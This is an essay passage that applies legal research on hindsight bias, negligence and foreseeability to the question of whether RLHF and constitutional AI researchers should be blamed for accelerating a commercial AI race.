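The evidence made the decision difficult. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24 per cent) wanted the city to have an operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57 per cent) held the city liable for not having one.

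The judge also warned about half of the jurors against hindsight and asked them to imagine how things might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, since 56 per cent of these jurors held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the experiments where imagining alternatives did help, people had to state their alternatives or list facts supporting them.

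Jurors who blamed the city put the chance of a flood at 18 per cent on average, not significantly different from the 16 per cent given by committee members who wanted an operator. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some jurors may have decided about liability first and then picked a number on the side of the 10 per cent threshold that fit their verdict. If so, part of the effect came from a wish to blame somebody for the flood, and a better estimate of the odds would not have removed that part.

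The jurors may have been right about the river's flood risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, which averages 10. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 12.5. That increase is a good reason to hire an operator for the next winter, but not to blame the city, which had to decide before the flood. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never thought systematically about when an outcome is evidence of the earlier odds or of a bad decision.

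Experience as a judge doesn't seem to prevent hindsight bias. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment that Guthrie published with Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich in 2001. They gave 165 judges the facts of a real case in which a court had penalized a prisoner for repeating a claim that he knew would fail. They told each judge that an appeal court had either upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a lighter one, and asked which result had been most likely.

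| What the judges read | Thought upholding most likely | Thought cancelling most likely | Thought a lighter penalty most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Penalty cancelled | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Lighter penalty ordered | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

The shares of judges who chose the result they had read about add up to 172 per cent. They would add up to about 100 per cent if knowing the result had made no difference. However, an appeal court's ruling is also legal authority, so the judges had some reason to learn from it. Guthrie also cites a study by Kip Viscusi that found little hindsight bias among judges at a law and economics conference.

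Patent law asks whether an invention would have been obvious, at the time, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, gave mock jurors the background to an invention, the earlier technology and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. Some also read one sentence revealing the solution. Of the people who hadn't seen the solution, 34 per cent thought a baseball training product was obvious and 23 per cent thought a fishing lure was. Among those who had, the figures were 71 and 54 per cent, as Mandel later reported in *A Nonobvious Comparison*. These gaps of 37 and 31 percentage points are large even for legal experiments, as the other studies Mandel lists found shifts of 24 to 34 per cent.

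Obviousness is hard to judge even without hindsight, because it requires imagining what somebody else knows. Mandel cites an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3 per cent.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to rate the care. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when the change was reversed. All the reviewers knew that the patient had been injured, so they were reacting only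 to how bad the injury was. A critic who thinks the AI race is a catastrophe may likewise judge safety researchers' carefulness more harshly than one who thinks it is a nuisance, even if both agree about what the researchers knew.

### Custom and professional standards

Courts can limit the influence of an outcome by judging people against a standard that existed before it. They usually compare a doctor's conduct with that of competent doctors, and in other negligence cases they accept an industry's custom as evidence of proper care. But they often rely on expert witnesses to say what good practice was, and knowing the outcome can bias that testimony. When Caplan and colleagues asked reviewers for this kind of judgment, the answers varied with the severity of the injury. A guideline written before the accident is therefore less exposed to hindsight bias than an expert's opinion given after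 it.

Christiano and his colleagues followed the custom of machine learning in 2017, when researchers normally published methods that worked. Judging them by custom would protect researchers who did what nearly every careful colleague was doing, but it would also excuse a whole field for sharing a bad habit. Judge Learned Hand refused to excuse an industry this way in 1932, when he held a tug company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but he thought an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

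It is also unclear whose custom should apply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its research private by default, so at least one group in alignment was more cautious than machine learning in general. Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they thought they would be more careful than whoever would otherwise do the work, so it would be unreasonable for them to ask to be judged by those other people's habits.

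### Deference to decisions made in good faith

American courts rarely second-guess company directors whose decisions lose money. Under the business judgment rule, a court generally lets a decision stand if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The judge examines how they made the decision and mostly does not assess whether it was a good one.

A similar rule would protect a researcher who looked into the chance of a race and honestly put it at 1 per cent, even if a race then happened. It would also excuse some honest but poor reasoning, such as considering only the most likely outcome when an unlikely one would be much worse.

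This rule might protect the RLHF researchers less than they would hope. It requires directors to inform themselves, and Christiano's account of the decision to use human feedback in 2017 mentions no discussion of acceleration. Researchers at AI companies also had salaries, prestige and sometimes shares at stake. Ngo's accusation of self-deception is largely an accusation of bad faith, so he could accept the rule and still find against some of them.

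A better reason not to copy courts' deference to company directors is that the people who would suffer from a reckless AI race had no choice about bearing the risk. Courts defer to directors partly because they want companies to take risks, and because shareholders have chosen to invest and can usually sell.

### Evidence that something was not obvious

In patent cases, courts look for evidence of how hard the problem seemed at the time, such as whether other inventors had tried and failed or the industry had needed a solution for years. Commercial success counts too, because somebody would probably have taken up a profitable idea sooner if it had been obvious.

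The RLHF researchers would do well under this test, because experienced people, including Demis Hassabis, had doubted that the method would work. ChatGPT's success would count in the researchers' favour, as a sign that other companies had missed something valuable. Habryka observes that no unconnected laboratory built its own RLHF system. This makes it more likely that the researchers caused the acceleration, but it also suggests that the acceleration was harder to foresee.

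Evidence that outsiders doubted a method helps defend people against the claim that everybody knew, but it would excuse too much if it also protected the inventors. Outsiders missed the value of RLHF because they didn't think it would work, whereas its developers thought it would. Someone who is nearly alone in believing in a method is also in the best position to ask what will happen if it succeeds.

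When an invention combined known parts, the federal appeals court for patents also required documentary evidence of an earlier teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them before it would call the invention obvious. According to *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, this test was designed largely to combat hindsight bias but led to worries that the government was granting too many patents. The Supreme Court rejected rigid use of the test in 2007.

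For RLHF, a similar test would require critics to produce a document written before ChatGPT's release that linked human feedback to a commercial race. The warning by Hendrycks and Mazeika comes close but does not make the link to competition. The test would protect researchers from warnings that people invented or improved afterwards. It would also excuse them for dangers that people widely discussed but never wrote down. That gap is serious because some employers discouraged staff from speaking publicly about risks.

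None of these devices reliably changes what jurors think. Mandel found that neither explicit warnings nor objective evidence cured the bias. In follow-up experiments reported in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel found that the suggestion test didn't produce the wrong decisions its critics feared, but didn't clearly reduce hindsight bias either. Mandel recommends splitting the decision so that people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention was.

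Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a procedure for expert witnesses proposed by the English judge Lord Justice Arnold. The experts first say what people in the field generally knew. Then they see the earlier technology and say which steps it would have made obvious. They read the patent only after that. This works for an obscure invention, such as a little-known fishing lure, but it would be hard to apply to RLHF because experts who understand language models almost certainly know about ChatGPT already.

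### Harm that nobody could have discovered

Product liability law often makes a manufacturer pay for a defect without any proof of carelessness. Many legal systems limit this liability with the development risks defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Izquierdo Grau's *Development risks defence in the digital age* describes the defence as one of the pillars of product liability law.

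The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps this defence and counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. To use the defence, a company has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Because the test is objective, a company can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the defect if other people could have discovered it.

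The defence depends on what people could have discovered when the product came out or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. The ability to send software updates counts as control. A company that can still update its chatbot may therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about a problem at launch.

EU countries don't have to let companies avoid liability in every case where a defect was undiscoverable. They can keep existing laws that make companies pay for such defects, and they can introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under these laws, a company can be liable without being at fault. Critics and defenders of RLHF could make the same distinction, since a company might owe something towards the harm an AI race causes even if none of its researchers did anything wrong.

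The European Union directive would not cover an AI race, because it applies only to injury, damage to property and loss of data. As a model for judging researchers, its defence is strict. It protects people from blame for what was unknowable, but a single published paper could be enough to defeat it, even one that nobody at the company had read. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper would therefore make the defence harder to apply to the release of ChatGPT.

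The defence would also excuse a field that had never tried to find out whether its work could cause harm. If nobody studies how new training methods affect competition between companies, little will be known about those effects, and everyone can use that lack of knowledge as a defence.

### When a written warning becomes evidence

In the Duluth experiment, the city's disaster commission had written a memorandum that listed car accidents, boat collisions and floods as possible hazards of the new bridge, and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. This was useful advice for the planning committee, but at the trial the bakery's lawyer used the memorandum against the city, and the head of the commission had to testify that the engineer who presented it was "overzealous". The bakery would have had a weaker case if nobody at the city had thought about floods. Everyone in the experiment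 heard about the memorandum, so the results don't show how much it influenced the verdict.

A hostile lawyer could use Daniels-Koch and Freedman's 2022 appendix in the same way, because it describes a worry and they published their method anyway. A colleague who had the same worry and kept quiet would have left nothing to quote. Blaming people for what they wrote down therefore discourages them from keeping the records needed to judge foreseeability fairly. Quoting those records can also mislead, because a lawyer who reads out the sentence about floods will probably leave out the boat collisions that never happened.

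American law shields some evidence. If a shop starts sweeping its floor every half-hour after a customer slips, the customer can't use the new routine to prove negligence. Without this rule, shops would have a reason to leave their floors dirty. By the same logic, if an AI company became more careful about publishing after ChatGPT, critics shouldn't treat the change as an admission of fault. Conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are usually protected too. But neither rule covers an ordinary memo that an engineer writes to colleagues before anything goes wrong.

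Even when a court excludes evidence, people who have seen it find it hard to ignore. Guthrie describes a study by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos in which Ohio judges considered the case of a man who said a petrol container had exploded in his hands. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable. Among those who also learned that the manufacturer had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, which another judge had ruled inadmissible, 25 per cent held it liable. Arguments about RLHF take place on public forums, where nobody can exclude evidence.

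The European directive makes it risky for a company to hide an existing warning. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the company has no warning to hand over if its staff never wrote one.

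## A fair standard of foreseeability for researchers

Branches of law differ in how much a bad result may count against a person who helped cause it. Philosophers have argued about the same problem, which they call moral luck, since Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers on it in 1976.

### How much of blame is hindsight

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) illustrates the problem of moral luck with two drivers, Frank and Su, who drive to work separately, both rested, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. On a principle that goes back to Kant, people are responsible only for what they can control. Philosophers have assumed that people nevertheless blame Frank more than Su, even when they compare the two directly. That extra blame would conflict with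 the principle, because the drivers differ only in something neither controlled. If ChatGPT had flopped, the people who trained InstructGPT would be in Su's position, although they would have made the same decisions.

Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants to find out what causes the extra blame. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that a downpour "nobody saw coming" flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children.

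People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer had weaker reasons to rule one out. They also blamed her more (*d* = 0.70) and thought she deserved much more punishment (*d* = 1.18). When Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for how good her reasons and how negligent she seemed, the outcome had no significant effect on blame. A similar calculation accounted for only about a third of the extra punishment.

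A calculation like this can't prove which judgment came first. A participant angry about the dead children could have decided to blame the farmer and then rated the farmer's reasons lower to match. Another experiment avoids some of this difficulty by having an expert witness say that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent. The outcome then made no significant difference to how negligent the farmer seemed, and the gap in blame shrank by almost half (*d* = 0.38). Hindsight therefore seems to explain much of the extra blame, but some of it comes directly from the outcome.

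Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found that bad outcomes increase blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, but they left open whether this is hindsight bias or sensible updating. Kneer and Skoczeń's best evidence for a bias comes from 84 people who read about a lucky farmer and an unlucky one side by side. More than 60 per cent blamed the two equally, and 86 per cent did when the story was about a driver speeding through a junction. About half still thought the lucky and unlucky people deserved different punishments.

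On reflection, most people seem to reject the extra blame they give when they see one case alone. This is in some tension with Aiyer and colleagues' heart surgery experiment, in which most participants said that outcomes should count when judging a decision. But calling a decision poor is not quite the same as blaming the person who made it, and those participants had read only one ending, just as everyone who judges the RLHF researchers has seen only one.

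### What scientists owe other people

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to think about the side effects of what they do. A landowner who burns the brush off a dry field without considering how to control the fire is negligent. If he knows the fire may spread and lights it without caring, he is reckless. Some risks are worth taking, so knowingly taking one is not always reckless. Douglas's example is speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital.

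Critics of RLHF therefore have to choose between accusing the researchers of negligence, for never thinking about a risk, and accusing them of recklessness, for knowing about it and going ahead. Nobody can be guilty of both over the same risk, so evidence for either charge is evidence against the other.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom from such duties. Douglas replies that nobody would let scientists test chemicals on children, however much they might learn. She also points out that scientists are often the only people who can see a danger coming. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and found that it couldn't. If scientists left this kind of thinking to other people, those people would need a say at every stage of the research, and scientists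 would lose most of their independence.

Bethe could answer his question with physics, but Paul Christiano couldn't have calculated in 2017 whether a training method would start a commercial race. A duty to think about the risk therefore can't include a duty to predict it correctly.

In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), John Forge tries to say how much foresight is reasonable. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review, he asks whether a scientist was in a position to know what might follow. He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse, because every scientist should know that research affects people. He also rejects the argument that nobody can foresee what research will find or how people will use it, because scientists usually have some idea of what they will find, and inventors who apply for patents have to foresee uses. But he accepts that results can be unpredictable when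 several lines of science and technology combine.

ChatGPT was that kind of combination, since it brought together a newer base model, human feedback, a chat format and a free web page. By contrast, the researchers were counting on human feedback to make AI more useful. On Forge's account, they should have foreseen that gain in usefulness but not necessarily the boom.

Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir object that Forge judges scientists as if they acted alone and doesn't account for institutional politics and power. Forge does accept that people are somewhat less to blame when they act on behalf of an organisation. Douglas goes further in a later talk, *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, arguing that the scientific community as a whole has more demanding standards to meet than individual scientists do. This seems right for AI, because a research field can pay people to study how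 new training methods affect competition between companies, which is too much to ask of one researcher.

### Six questions about a decision

A fair judgment of a decision should start with what people knew when it was made, or could have found out with little effort. The amount of effort matters because people can find out almost anything if they put in enough. A researcher could ask three sceptical colleagues in an afternoon whether a method might start a race, but a thorough study of the software market might take two years and still be wrong.

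A fair standard also depends on who had the information. A company that has watched customers use a model for a year knows things that an outside researcher can't. Douglas thinks it is easier to establish what a scientist should have known than what an ordinary citizen should have, because scientists work in close communities and regularly discuss the implications of their work. This description fits AI companies less well, since some discouraged staff from discussing risks in public.

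A researcher may be able to foresee what kind of effect her work will have, how large it will be, or only that it might happen. She may expect human feedback to attract customers without knowing how many. She may also think a race is unlikely but still too likely to ignore. In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that scientists would be remiss not to consider rare but severe risks from AI, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a reminder of why such risks matter. Being unable to predict the size of an effect is therefore a weak excuse for never considering it.

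Whether someone had a duty to ask about the effects of their research depends on how bad the harm could be, how much control they had and how easy it was to ask. Safety researchers had an additional reason to ask. According to Richard Ngo, their community's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so a project's effect on capabilities was part of their measure of success.

Blame also requires that the researchers had a better alternative. They could have waited, published less or kept a method out of products, but each of these would have had drawbacks. If every alternative was worse, they did nothing wrong, even if they foresaw the harm perfectly.

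Lastly, judges should ask whether they would say the same if the outcome had been mild. Suppose ChatGPT had attracted some curious users for a month and then faded. A critic who would have had no complaint about InstructGPT in that case is judging OpenAI's luck. Defenders can imagine a worse outcome, such as a race that had already ended in disaster, and ask whether they would still call RLHF a reasonable bet.

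### How the answers change between 2017 and 2022

| | RLHF, 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | Constitutional AI, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew | It worked on games and simulated robots, but looked less promising on text | Raters much preferred it to GPT-3, and customers had used early versions for about a year | ChatGPT was popular, and two papers had warned of capability gains |
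| Who knew most | The few researchers who expected it to work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| How foreseeable a race was | A remote risk | A real risk of unknown size | Much easier to foresee, though the paper's own effect was unclear |
| Duty to ask | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Main alternative | A less striking demonstration | Keeping the method out of products | Keeping the method private |

The researchers of 2017 expected RLHF to work, so they had reason to ask what would happen if it did. But a commercial race depended on several later events, and the results on text gave little reason to expect them. Christiano doesn't mention acceleration in his account of the decision to use human feedback, though he wrote it years later and may have left things out.

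If nobody asked in 2017 whether the research might speed up AI, that was a lapse, but probably a minor one, because failing to ask does harm only if the answer would have changed the decision. An honest estimate at the time might well have put the chance of a race near 1 per cent, and the researchers would then have gone ahead. A critic who thinks the chance was clearly higher needs evidence from 2017.

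By January 2022, OpenAI had measured how much people preferred InstructGPT and was making it the default for paying customers, so it already knew that human feedback made the product better. Some increase in competition was foreseeable, because any company that improves a product can expect its rivals to respond, but the size of the boom was not. Similar models were available to developers for most of that year without causing a sensation, and ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it.

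OpenAI could have published its measurements and left the method out of its products. Its customers would have had a less useful model, and rivals could still have copied the method from the paper. OpenAI could also have talked to the other companies. The most likely competitors also employed people who were worried about alignment, and in *What just happened?* Ngo calls the later launch of ChatGPT "a colossal coordination failure" within their community. Talks might have failed, but they would have taken little effort and could have shown whether another company was about to do the same thing.

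The people responsible were negligent if they never considered competition before making InstructGPT the default. If they did consider it and thought the benefits were worth the risk, a critic would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, which is much harder without agreed figures for the benefits or the harm. Christiano had left OpenAI by 2022, so his account of 2017 can't settle which of these happened. Few people would criticise the January decision today if ChatGPT had flopped, so critics should check whether they are judging the November launch instead. Oliver Habryka would pass this test if, as he remembers, he was already objecting to RLHF about two years before he wrote his 2023 comments.

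Anthropic published constitutional AI when a race was much easier to foresee. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, so it had thought about the danger, at least for its products. Hindsight is also less of a problem, because Anthropic's researchers already knew that ChatGPT was popular when they published. Anyone judging their decision still has to set aside everything that happened from 2023 onwards.

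But the case for blaming them is still weak, because nobody has shown that the paper sped up AI by any particular amount, and as more companies joined the race, each new paper probably made less difference to it. Keeping the method private would also have denied other companies a way to make their models less harmful, while Anthropic kept any savings for itself. Acceleration became easier to foresee between 2017 and December 2022, but the evidence that the work caused it is weakest for the latest paper, whose authors had the most warning.

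### Lowering trust without assigning blame

Someone deciding whom to fund next year needs to know whether a group's way of making decisions tends to go wrong. For that purpose, outcomes are fair evidence. Suppose a funder thinks a group's way of deciding is equally likely to be poor or sound. Suppose also that poor ways of deciding lead to bad outcomes 60 per cent of the time and sound ones 30 per cent of the time. If one of the group's projects turns out badly, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that its way of deciding is poor:

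(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The funder should trust the group less and examine its next proposal more carefully. But there is still a one in three chance that the group's way of deciding is sound, so the loss of trust is a poor reason to call anyone negligent.

The formula depends on how much more often poor decisions lead to an outcome than sound ones do, not on how severe the outcome is. If poor decisions led to catastrophe 35 per cent of the time and sound ones 30 per cent, a catastrophe would raise the probability that the decision was poor to only 54 per cent. A catastrophe should lower trust more than a small failure does only if sound decisions seldom lead to catastrophe.

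A second bad outcome would raise the probability from 67 to 80 per cent if it were independent of the first. Ngo's examples from three companies overlap too much to be independent, so counting them as three separate failures would make the group look worse than the evidence supports.

Sam Marks of Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning to himself. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, and said that if it had had bad consequences, he should stop following it rather than argue that "this time will be different". Whether he should stop therefore depended on whether alignment research had made things worse, and he wasn't convinced that it had.

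The same figures show why this uncertainty matters so much. A good outcome would lower the probability that the policy is poor to about 36 per cent. Suppose Marks thinks it equally likely that the research made things worse or better:

0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 0.52

He would have learned almost nothing about his policy, since he started at 50 per cent. Even if he knew the outcome was bad, he would need a better policy to switch to. Other things being equal, a new policy with a 50 per cent chance of being poor would be better than one with a 67 per cent chance, but giving up safety research altogether is also a policy and could be a poor one. Marks said a clearly better kind of work would persuade him without any assessment of the past, but he didn't see one.

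Ngo would rather look at how people reason. He asks whether someone who concludes that their work is good for the world relied on easily corrupted reasoning. Direct evidence of bad reasoning, such as a researcher changing arguments whenever one fails, can be better evidence about a policy than its results. But this is true only if people collect it without knowing the results, because knowing that a policy failed makes ordinary reasoning look worse.

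People who want to learn from a failure also need to look beyond whoever made the final decision. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend following modern safety engineering by looking at the many factors that contributed to an accident instead of searching for one root cause. The factors they list include pressure from competitors, incentives within the field and how prudent an organisation's leaders are. A review of InstructGPT like this could conclude that OpenAI needed someone whose job was to ask about competition, without finding that any individual had behaved badly.

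### Aids to fairer judgment

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways of reducing the effect of a known outcome. Asking people to estimate the odds before they learned the ending helped only a little and made no significant difference to blame. Describing both possible endings and then saying which one had happened worked much better. This roughly halved the gap in blame in the flood story, from a *d* of 0.94 to 0.48, and left no significant gap in the story about the speeding driver. Anyone writing a history of RLHF could easily do something similar by describing, before the chapter on ChatGPT's success, how the launch might have failed.

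The expert's estimate of 5 per cent also worked well, although more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood higher. A dated forecast could serve the same purpose, with the advantage that its author can't have known the outcome. If a researcher had written in 2017 that RLHF had a 2 per cent chance of starting a race, critics would now have to explain why 2 per cent was unreasonable. But researchers have an interest in giving low estimates for their own projects, so the forecasts should come from several people, including some who oppose the work. A forecast also does little good if employees fear that someone will later use it against them.

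Ngo proposes that people publicly state the beliefs their decisions depend on, which he calls cruxes, and this could help too. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. His example is Dario Amodei, who he says never publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities. If Amodei had, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to advance the frontier. Ngo says no employee has publicly resigned over the change.

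Stating a crux would have been useful for RLHF too. If Christiano had published his expectation that debate between AI systems would become interesting with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, colleagues could have asked him to reconsider the plan as soon as the experiments disappointed him, perhaps before ChatGPT was released.

Marks checks his own motives differently, by asking how he would feel if Anthropic published his research. If he thinks it would be good for every AI developer to have it, he is probably not doing it just to help Anthropic win. He admits that he has been publishing less recently, partly because some of his work also makes models more valuable commercially. His check can reveal favouritism towards an employer, but it can't identify methods that speed up every developer. The RLHF researchers would have passed it easily, because they published their method for all their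 competitors to read.

Ideally, the judges wouldn't know the outcome. That is hardly possible for RLHF, but nobody knows yet how current projects will turn out. Ngo predicts that work on automating alignment research will speed up AI self-improvement much more than the work's supporters expect. A panel could apply the six questions to that work now, record its verdict and leave it unchanged whatever happens. If the work later leads to a surge in capabilities, people could measure how much of the subsequent criticism came from hindsight by comparing it with the panel's verdict.

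### Credit for holding back

Judging people only by the harm they cause overlooks those who saw a risk and stopped. Jan Kulveit belongs to the Prague group that in 2023 chose not to share its ideas for making language models more capable. He thinks that if the group had pursued them, it might have grown and its members might have become richer or more famous. It got almost no credit for holding back. He makes a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about AI. If Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he might never have joined the company, and hardly anybody would have noticed him.

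One reason for this, which Marks mentions, is that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so reviews of people's past impact favour those who acted. When a researcher drops a dangerous project, nothing happens, which looks the same as if the project had been harmless or useless.

One commenter thought Kulveit's complaint missed the point, because someone who believes that faster AI may kill everyone should obviously prefer trouble with funding to helping speed it up. Kulveit answered that most people can't keep making that sacrifice. He said their beliefs gradually change until the better-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people only produce cleverer justifications. If he is right, the lack of credit for restraint also makes people worse at foreseeing harm, since those who recognise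 a risk and act on it lose money and status.

Rewarding restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have held back. One commenter pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell someone who decided against joining an AI company from someone who wasn't qualified to join. It might be more practical to give people negative credit for harm, much as governments tax pollution. But that would require estimating the harm, and Habryka's estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up AI is several times Christiano's.

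Ngo expects groups that give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. Kulveit's group has attracted more funding since the start of 2026, though he doesn't think this changes his argument. Funders could help by counting a dated, confidential note about an abandoned project as completed work. They would need someone who could tell whether the idea had been dangerous or just bad.
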